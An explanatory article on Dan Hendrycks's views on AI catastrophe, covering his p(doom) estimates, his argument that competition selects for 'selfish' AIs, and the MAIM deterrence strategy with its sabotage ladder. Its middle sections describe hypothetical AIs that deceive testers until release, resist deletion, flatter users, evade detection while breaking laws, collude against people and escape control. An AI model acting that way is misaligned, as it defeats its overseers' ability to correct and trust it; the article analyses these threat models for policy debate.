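# Dan Hendrycks on AI catastrophe, from a p(doom) above 80 percent to a strategy of deterrence

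## Who is Dan Hendrycks, and how high has he put the risk?

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher and the executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. He founded CAIS after completing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Specialists already knew him for introducing GELU with Kevin Gimpel in 2016 and leading the team behind MMLU in 2020. GELU is a small mathematical function that many language models apply inside their layers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that became a standard measure of such models' knowledge.

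Outside the field, Hendrycks is best known for two positions. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 80 percent and argued that competition would favour AIs over people. In 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and his co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposed that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to build the most powerful AI.

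Both positions depend on distinguishing two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the cognitive breadth and skill of a capable human. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People disagree about what counts as AGI. Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak told a conference in November 2026 that today's models already do, as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). The worst fears are about superintelligence, because people might be unable to correct or stop systems that outthink them.

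### The early research agenda

In 2021 Hendrycks treated AI risk mainly as an engineering problem. With Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, he published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which divided the work into four areas. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working in unusual conditions or under attack. Monitoring covers tools for detecting hazards in a model, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to give wrong answers with high confidence. Alignment means building models that pursue what people want. This is difficult because developers have to train a model on a measurable proxy for the goal, and a strong enough optimiser can score well on the proxy while missing the goal. Systemic safety deals with the model's surroundings, for example by using machine learning to defend computer networks or to help officials make good decisions in a crisis.

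Only a quarter of this AI safety programme deals with the problem of a machine with the wrong goals. The rest resembles the safety work that engineers do on aircraft or power stations. The programme has no separate heading for competition between companies, which Hendrycks would call the largest risk factor two years later.

A year later, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika asked which research should count as safety research. Their paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), takes its title from "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They saw a problem in how safety and general capability tend to rise together. A larger model usually makes fewer factual mistakes, so a laboratory can train one, measure the drop in mistakes and report progress on safety, even though it has also built a more powerful system that may bring new dangers. Hendrycks and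 Mazeika therefore asked researchers to show that a project improves safety more than it improves capability, and drew up a questionnaire for the purpose.

CAIS adopted the principle for its own work and, according to its *Research Projects*, does not pursue research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. The rule is hard to apply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, made chatbots better behaved. It also made them good enough to sell to millions of people, and the sales paid for larger models. A researcher filling in the questionnaire beforehand would have had to foresee this commercial effect to weigh it against the better behaviour.

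### A p(doom) above 80 percent

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI leading to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People often give the number without a time limit or an exact definition of the outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for paths that range from bad actors turning AI into a weapon to advanced systems escaping human control.

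In 2023, Hendrycks wrote that he put the risk above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years before. His estimate appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of estimates on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some lists date the remark to December 2023, but that is too late, because the economist Tyler Cowen, who disputes Hendrycks's argument about competition, was already citing the figure in April.

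Two years before early 2023 was 2021, so the 20 percent estimate dates from the period of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Going from 20 to 80 percent means going from odds of one to four to odds of four to one. By the rules of probability, that change requires evidence about sixteen times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. Hendrycks did not identify that evidence in his short remark. His argument about natural selection among AIs, published in March 2023, is the obvious candidate, but only the timing connects it to the change.

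Hendrycks also did not define the outcome, set a time limit or name any conditions. Paul Christiano's more careful estimates from 2023 show why these omissions matter. Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46 percent. He could have reported either number as his p(doom).

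| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, early 2023 | above 80% | "doom", undefined | none given |
| Hendrycks, September 2023 | 80% | a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity | if an international arms race takes place |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | the same 10 years |
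| Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, 2023 | about 20% | her own death from AI | before 2100 |

Hendrycks's September figure comes from a profile in Time, and it fits badly with the earlier one. He told the magazine that an international arms race in AI would have an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall probability has to be an average of the cases with and without a race, weighted by how likely each is:

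P(catastrophe) = P(race) × 0.8 + P(no race) × P(catastrophe without a race)

Hendrycks's overall estimate should be an average of the risk with a race and the risk without one, weighted by how likely each is. With the risk in a race at 80 percent, the average could exceed 80 percent only if a world without a race were more dangerous, and Hendrycks clearly believes the reverse. If he thought a race was 90 percent likely, and catastrophe 30 percent likely without one, the total would be 75 percent. Perhaps "doom" in the earlier remark included more than mass death, or perhaps his estimate had fallen a little by September. The simplest explanation is that both figures are round numbers for "very likely" and are not precise to the nearest five points.

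Even as a rough number, Hendrycks's figure of more than 80 percent is far above the middle of the field. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. Among well-known people who take the danger seriously, Yoshua Bengio gave about 20 percent in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton's public estimates range from 10 percent to more than 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to Hendrycks with 70 percent.

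*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* was compiled by some of the most pessimistic people in the debate, yet it objects to putting a single number on the risk. It argues that such a number hides the difference between a person who thinks the world cannot prevent the catastrophe and one who thinks it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second belief for the first, high estimates could bring about a disaster that people were able to prevent.

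The objection bears directly on Hendrycks because his estimate is easy to mistake for fatalism. He told Time that he expected an arms race unless there was strong international coordination, and that he hoped governments or international institutions would deal with the competitive pressure. His 80 percent is a forecast of what people will do as much as of what machines can do, so it gives a reason to change people's behaviour.

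He has given no newer number, and lists of p(doom) figures from late 2026 still carry the remark from 2023. His later comments are similarly bleak but aren't estimates. In 2023 he took some comfort in thinking he would have to work for at most another 20 years, since by then either his job would be automated or he and everyone else would be dead. That is the closest he has come to giving a time limit. In August 2025 he told The Atlantic, for its article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around. *Suicidal Compassion*, his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, warns that AI systems could become capable of causing human extinction "in the near future". Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent could make the same claim, because it concerns what AI could do rather than how likely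 extinction is.

### Statements, advisory posts and a failed bill

Hendrycks reached a wide public in May 2023, when CAIS published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made the subject respectable. Because it gave no probability and proposed no policy, Bengio, who put the risk at 20 percent, and Hendrycks, who put it at 80, could both sign it, as could the heads of the companies building AI.

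Within months Hendrycks was working with xAI, a new competitor to those companies. After reports that Elon Musk was starting the company, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, had warned that another competitor would probably leave every developer with less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee at xAI, to ask how it meant to approach the problem, and the exchange led xAI to recruit him. He became its safety adviser at a salary of $1 a year, with no equity, and stayed on as head of CAIS.

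Hendrycks told Time that the newsletter's warning still stood. "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor," he said, and he had raised the point with Musk at their first meeting. He defended his role at xAI by arguing that Musk's money would make it a leading company with or without him, so he would rather be there to advise on safety. How well that defence holds up depends on how much an adviser paid one dollar can change, and on whether his name made the company look safer than it was. He also thought the companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction", because the most dangerous competition would come once militaries understood what AI could do for them.

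In 2024 Hendrycks played a big part in drafting a Californian bill, SB 1047, as Goldman reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (2024). The CAIS Action Fund, the centre's sister organisation for political advocacy, co-sponsored it. The bill applied to the largest models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan against disasters such as mass-casualty weapons, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill as a threat to innovation. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored where people used them.

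During negotiations over the bill, critics accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He had invested in Gray Swan AI, which develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models, and the bill would have required developers to undergo audits. Hendrycks answered on X that he would sell his stake and continue as an unpaid adviser. The critics had a point about appearances, since the bill would have enlarged his company's market. The charge is weaker as evidence about his motives, because he had argued for outside checks on AI for years and gave up the investment when he had to choose between it and the bill.

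Also in 2024 he published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, based on material from his course. That November he took a second advisory post, at Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He again took no equity, and he told Goldman that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI. Scale's chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with him a few months later.

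### November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Hendrycks was attacking Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by name. He had laid the groundwork in a September essay on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. He argued that if AIs turn out to be sentient and capable of far more pleasure than people, a consistent utilitarian should prefer a universe full of happy AIs to one that keeps humans in charge, and might accept a risk of human extinction to get it. He found utilitarians most concentrated at Anthropic.

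His evidence for that last step is weak. It consists largely of marriages, a shared house and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He acknowledges in the essay that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. His case depends on what such people might do if they had to choose between human survival and a much happier universe, and their family ties are poor evidence of that.

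On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good", a phrase that recalls the September essay. They concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but say that Anthropic, unlike them, uses a reputation for safety to its advantage.

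In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presents itself as having joined a coalition. But Constantin, in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), names CAIS as the organiser, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. She also reports that CAIS accuses Anthropic of pitching self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, of dropping the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February to pause whatever its competitors did, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The allegation about the policy is the easiest to test, because Anthropic publishes the text and anyone can compare the versions.

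The signatories are an odd mix, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze and Nate Soares. Igor Babuschkin, who has since left xAI, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Two months earlier, Hendrycks had quoted Verdon in AI Frontiers as an example of people content to see AI replace humanity. But in the same essay he judged the utilitarians in AI companies a greater threat than people like Verdon, because they have more influence and their view sounds kinder, which explains how the two men could end up on one list. In a comment that Constantin quotes, Hendrycks said the signatories agree on very little, but all see a threat in a firm that mistakes "its own dominance" for the good of everyone.

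Hendrycks spoke at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on the day the statement appeared. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. If he had still been advising xAI, he would have been denouncing one laboratory while being paid a dollar by its competitor.

On stage he went well beyond Anthropic's position. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, and so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". He proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more secure. According to Constantin, Hodak, who was on the same panel, objected that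 enforcing such a pause would take a surveillance state.

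## Why does he expect AI to displace people?

Hendrycks expects people to hand power to AI systems little by little, because a company or army that refuses will lose to one that doesn't. This could happen without a malicious AI or a sudden escape from a laboratory. He argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will act on AIs much as natural selection acts on animals, and that the AIs that gain influence at human expense will spread furthest.

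He starts from the premise that evolution doesn't depend on biology. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these Lewontin conditions requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome added tabs, extensions and video, users moved to it, and Microsoft eventually retired Internet Explorer in favour of Edge, which runs on the same technology as Chrome.

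AI development easily meets the conditions for selection. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, so AIs vary. Developers reuse old code, data and designs and imitate their rivals' successes, so traits carry over. Customers adopt some systems far more widely than others. Hendrycks concludes that selection among AIs is certain, and that only its strength is uncertain, depending on how fast AIs change, how many kinds there are and how hard their makers compete.

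His argument depends mostly on his next premise, that selection will favour "selfish" AIs. Hendrycks uses the word roughly as biologists do, to describe a trait that helps its carrier to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the carrier intends. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate with him sooner.

An AI that runs half of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that does a single small job, so it is more likely to survive. An AI that tells people what they want to hear may attract more users than one that tells the truth. Hendrycks also compares an agent whose rule is "never break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it should earn more for its owner, and other firms will copy it.

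He defines selfishness very broadly. An AI that takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed counts, even if it has no concept of a person. So does an AI that says "ouch!" and makes its owner reluctant to delete it. The definition would even cover a power loom, since it also replaced workers. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that companies will choose selfish AIs, but harder to show that the result is dangerous.

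Finally, Hendrycks argues that people won't be able to keep up. Computer chips work at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second a person has. It could also copy itself perfectly, while people need about 20 years to raise and educate a new adult.

He also does not expect the usual sources of cooperation in nature to protect people. Animals return favours to partners who can repay them, and people would have little to offer AIs. Animals make sacrifices for relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Cooperative groups often beat uncooperative ones, but slow human members would hold back a group of AIs. Hendrycks writes that people would eventually become "a displaced, second-class species".

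This differs from the older fear that a single AI with a badly chosen goal will escape control and kill everyone. If Hendrycks is right, building a perfectly safe AI in one laboratory does not solve the problem, because less careful developers can still build AIs that outcompete it.

### What the mathematics settles

Hendrycks supports his argument with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, though he doesn't write it out. The equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

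change in Z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, and Z is the population's average. An individual leaves w copies, and the population's average is W. The difference in the trait between the copies and the original is d. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, an average (E) across the population, measures the effect of changes made in copying.

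As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of all AI agents are self-promoting (z = 1) and half are cautious (z = 0). In each round, self-promoting agents leave 1.2 copies on average and cautious agents leave 1.0, so W is 1.1. Every copy is exact, so d is zero and the last term drops out. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1.2) − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05

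Dividing by 1.1 gives about 0.045, so the self-promoting share rises from 50 to 54.5 percent in one round. After ten rounds, the ratio of self-promoting to cautious agents is 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2 to 1, so about 86 percent of agents are self-promoting.

A small advantage adds up quickly, and AI generations may be very short. But the same equation applies if cautious agents have the advantage. If people copied the cautious agents at 1.2 and the self-promoting ones at 1.0, the covariance would be −0.05, and the self-promoting share would fall to about 14 percent after ten rounds. Even in the original example, developers could hold the share at 50 percent indefinitely by finding and retraining one in twelve of the self-promoting copies.

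Whether AIs will become more selfish therefore depends on whether more self-promoting AIs are copied more often, and on how well developers can spot and remove the trait. Neither can be determined from the mathematics alone.

Hendrycks argues that competition favours riskier systems, using chess computers as an example. Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, but developers gave up this transparency for the better performance of deep learning. To show that correction is unreliable, he cites Volkswagen, whose cars cut their emissions only when their software detected a test. A clever AI could likewise behave well until its release. The chess example shows that developers will give up a safety property for performance, but an opaque system is not necessarily selfish.

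### Ways to resist selection

Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes several partial defences, so that if one fails to stop a danger, another may.

Some of the proposed safeguards work on a single AI. Developers could have it consult a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for rival moral theories bargain and vote. Theories that people find more credible would get more delegates. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, or use other AIs to search the AI's network for signs of deception.

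Other defences apply to the whole population of AIs. Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain any AI trying to dominate the rest. He admits that the coalition would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and that the result would be catastrophic if its AIs colluded against people. He also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, and to withhold legal rights from AIs for several decades so that people stay free to switch them off.

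Finally, he proposes that companies and states cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. By his logic this matters most, because owners have a reason to drop any safeguard that makes their AI less competitive.

### Cowen asks for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen couldn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so persuasive. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that biology and economics have many formal models of selection and asked why Hendrycks had not built one. He wanted any such model to include two simple facts.

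One is that people copy the AIs that please them. Users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 because it served them better, and Cowen doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant any more than they want a ruthless employee. The other is that people can use contracts to discipline an agent. In economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk can take on all the gains and losses from its work, which gives it every reason to do the work well. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, but people will stop investing in it if it shirks altogether.

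Cowen also found the paper's evidence on bad incentives thin. Hendrycks describes a Paris dog that earned steaks for rescuing children from the Seine and began pushing them in, and people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Cowen called the dog anomalous and the cobra story "likely outright false".

His point about pleasing users is directly relevant to the sign of the covariance. Hendrycks had anticipated it in an appendix, where he argues that people are rarely free to choose the safest AI and instead pick whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little use in separating human choice from natural selection. An AI that pleases its owner may also harm everyone else. For example, a trading agent might cheat the other side without getting caught. Contracts have a similar weakness, because they work only if people can tell good work from work that merely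 looks good.

Cowen's objection to the probability is stronger. He asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces a chance of doom above 80 percent, and offered to talk Hendrycks down to 79. Even if selection favours selfish AIs, the probability of catastrophe depends on how strong the selection is, how soon it takes effect and whether governments intervene. Hendrycks's paper does not quantify any of these.

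### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich developed the point about human choice. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AIs, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

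They don't claim that domesticating an AI makes it safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AIs to kill. But they deny that competition between companies must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it.

Aviation is weaker evidence against Hendrycks than it looks. He cites it as a model for regulating AI, but warns that its rules are "written in blood", because they came after fatal accidents. A plane crash also harms the airline's own customers, while a ruthless AI may harm people its owner never meets.

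Boudry and Friederich also answer the argument from deception. They argue that an AI that hides its selfishness to escape correction must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about this, but selection needs only a few selfish AIs to start with, and flawed training could produce those by accident.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would evolve much as Hendrycks fears if they went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. In 2026 the debate turned to how close that is. In April, in *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think current methods are gradually moving towards the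 ecosystem scenario.

They also think the comparison with farm animals is flawed, because breeders select cows for milk while developers select AIs for intelligence, which is the advantage that lets people control cows. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, and Hendrycks is worried about AIs that would run companies.

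Boudry has a better answer to the worry that anyone can copy and modify an AI once its developer publishes it. He argues that the thousands of people modifying it would still act as breeders, and that their varied demands make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in one direction. He still finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, through an accident or malice. He expects an endless contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting down the feral ones.

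In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says the three want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

These critics reject the inference that selection will make AIs selfish, though none disputes that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI. Selection would favor selfishness only if competition overrides what buyers, developers and regulators would otherwise choose, so Hendrycks's case depends on how much competitive pressure companies and states are under.

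### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks described that pressure in more detail in June 2023, in a survey with his CAIS colleagues Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the dangers into four classes by cause.

| Risk | Cause | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | someone intends harm | terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | better biosecurity, limits on access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
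| AI race | competition pushes people to take risks | armies automate retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war | safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | accidents in complex organisations | a laboratory leaks a dangerous model | audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | people can't control the AI's own goals | an AI pretends to be obedient until it has enough power | research on keeping AIs under control |

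The evidence for malicious use is the most concrete. In 2022 researchers altered an AI that designed harmless drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The danger from rogue AIs is closest to the usual picture of a machine with the wrong goals. It doesn't depend on natural selection, because an AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a flawed objective even if it had no competitors.

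Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They imagine military leaders who believe that giving AIs more autonomy carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction, but that holding back means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country may take the risk, and their rivals can reason the same way. Companies face a milder version of this pressure. Ford calculated that fixing the Pinto's dangerous fuel tank would cost $11 a car, decided that this was too expensive, and sold the car without the fix.

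The chapter on races repeats the natural selection argument, with social media as the example. Platforms keep the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the rest, so the most addictive ones survive. The chapter also offers evidence that competition can override good intentions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too.

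This history supports Hendrycks's claim that developers aren't free to choose. It is weaker evidence about the AIs themselves, because a company can chase revenue and still weed out deceptive models. Boudry argues that the laboratories do this because customers and regulators want obedient products.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed addressing competition between states through treaties and shared safety standards, with ways to verify and enforce them. They suggested that countries might develop advanced AI together, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Nuclear powers would promise to leave any decision to launch to humans, and better cyberdefence would make attacks less likely to succeed. Hendrycks did not yet propose that states deter one another with threats of sabotage.

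### People who might choose it

In the 2023 papers, people lose control mostly because competition leaves them little choice. His 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, *Suicidal Compassion*, adds that they could also lose it because some of the people building AI decide that replacing humanity is right.

The essay builds on the "utility monster," a thought experiment that philosophers devised as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarianism would require giving it everything and leaving people with nothing. Hendrycks thinks sentient AIs could be such beings, and he worries that some utilitarians now accept this conclusion. He cites the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who describe a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99 percent of resources and people keep the rest. He infers from the tiny human share that utilitarians would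 sacrifice people if they had to choose between them and the AIs.

Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit the power of AIs. Utilitarians who trusted the AIs' values more than the voters' might then release systems capable of taking control. To show that such views are common, he quotes the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they believe AIs would be morally superior. This is one researcher's estimate, and it doesn't cover how many of those people could act on the belief.

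Hendrycks had already warned in 2023 that an AI might reason its way to utilitarianism and replace people, and he had criticised technologists who welcomed machine successors. In the essay, he focuses instead on the moral theory of the AI's makers. This requires a different remedy, because a treaty that ended the race would not stop someone who wanted AIs to take over. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, and companies depend less on particular employees, the US government could block utilitarian influence inside those companies.

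Effective altruists who discussed the essay replied that even a committed utilitarian has no reason to hurry. An AI that escapes control will pursue whatever goals its training produced, and these may have nothing to do with anyone's happiness, including its own. Utilitarians may also doubt that AIs can feel pleasure, or fear that they would suffer, and so prefer to keep people in charge. This is a good reply to the charge that utilitarianism favours reckless development, but it is less convincing against Hendrycks's story about the vote, in which the utilitarians believe that the AIs already share their values.

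His critics also objected that he rejects impartiality, the principle that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, because he dislikes its conclusions. They argued that slave owners would have disliked those conclusions too. Hendrycks recommends that AIs follow common-sense morality, and he offers a theory called Eigenism as a formal version of it. The theory weights concern for others by how closely connected they are, so parents may put their own children first. According to one critic, the paper that sets out the theory departs from common sense by giving a family dog about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

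## What does Superintelligence Strategy propose?

In 2023 Hendrycks told Time that company laboratories might be a distraction, because militaries would realize how much AI mattered to national security. Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) based a strategy for governments on that prediction. It compares advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which states want for its power but cannot risk letting terrorists have.

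*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, which the authors call their principal idea, great powers threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. Under nonproliferation, they keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Competitiveness covers the chips, weapons and laws that a state needs to stay strong in the meantime.

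### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. If a company built one AI that did world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and ran 10,000 copies, it would in theory have the labour of a million researchers. Their argument doesn't depend on a million-fold gain. Bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips for experiments could make the gain far smaller, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

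A recursion tempts governments because it might produce superintelligence, which could then produce every later weapon. Superintelligence Strategy distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that fear, perhaps because it had sensors that reveal every hidden submarine or a missile shield that stops any retaliation. These systems are speculative, and the paper concedes that even a state with the designs might need years to develop the industrial capacity to build them.

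A recursion is also the most likely way to lose control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if people start one at full speed. Today's safeguards are only moderately reliable, and each new generation of AI would need better ones. Nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Inspecting every step would slow the research to human speed, so a state in a race would be tempted to skip the inspections.

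Superintelligence Strategy cites the first atomic test to show how far an AI race could distort judgement. Some physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent, more than 30,000 times higher.

The danger grows if several states gamble separately. With invented numbers, suppose that five states each start a recursion with an independent 10 percent chance of losing control. The chance that at least one of them does is

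1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If each attempt carried a 10 percent risk, it would take about 15 attempts to reach the 80 percent that Hendrycks gave Time for an arms race. With a 42 percent risk each, it would take three. His figure therefore makes sense only if the risk of a typical attempt is well above 10 percent, or if states make many attempts.

### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation. The argument has five steps.

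1. A state starts a project to gain sole control of superintelligence.
2. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dictate terms to its rivals. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone.
3. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They can stop it fairly easily, because the project depends on large, visible data centres and on employees whom spies can recruit.
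5. The state foresees the sabotage and gives up the bid.

The second step, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents as the central dilemma, has the odd consequence that safety research cannot reassure a rival. If American engineers proved that their superintelligence would obey every order, China would worry less about it escaping human control and more about what the United States would order it to do.

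For the fourth step, Superintelligence Strategy considers how a state might protect its project. No data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool it or to add more chips later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction or threaten something else that the state values.

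The evidence that states would attack is more mixed. Superintelligence Strategy notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, but neither attack happened. The paper's better precedent is Stuxnet, because that computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities.

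### The ladder and the rules around it

A state that wants to stop a rival has choices short of war. The authors arrange them in an escalation ladder.

| Rung | What the state does | Why it might choose this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | finds out what the rival is building | it needs to know whether the project is a threat |
| Covert sabotage | secretly spoils the training of a model | training often goes wrong anyway, so the rival may not suspect an attack |
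| Overt cyberattack | openly disrupts a data centre or its power supply | secret methods have failed |
| Physical attack | strikes a data centre or power plant | it fears domination or extinction more than war, though the authors think such attacks are probably unnecessary |
| Broader hostilities | threatens targets unrelated to AI | the situation is dire and nothing else has worked |

A standoff like this could easily turn into a war by mistake, so Superintelligence Strategy proposes several rules. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would build big data centres far from cities, as they once did with missile silos. They would also develop better cyberweapons to reduce their need for missiles.

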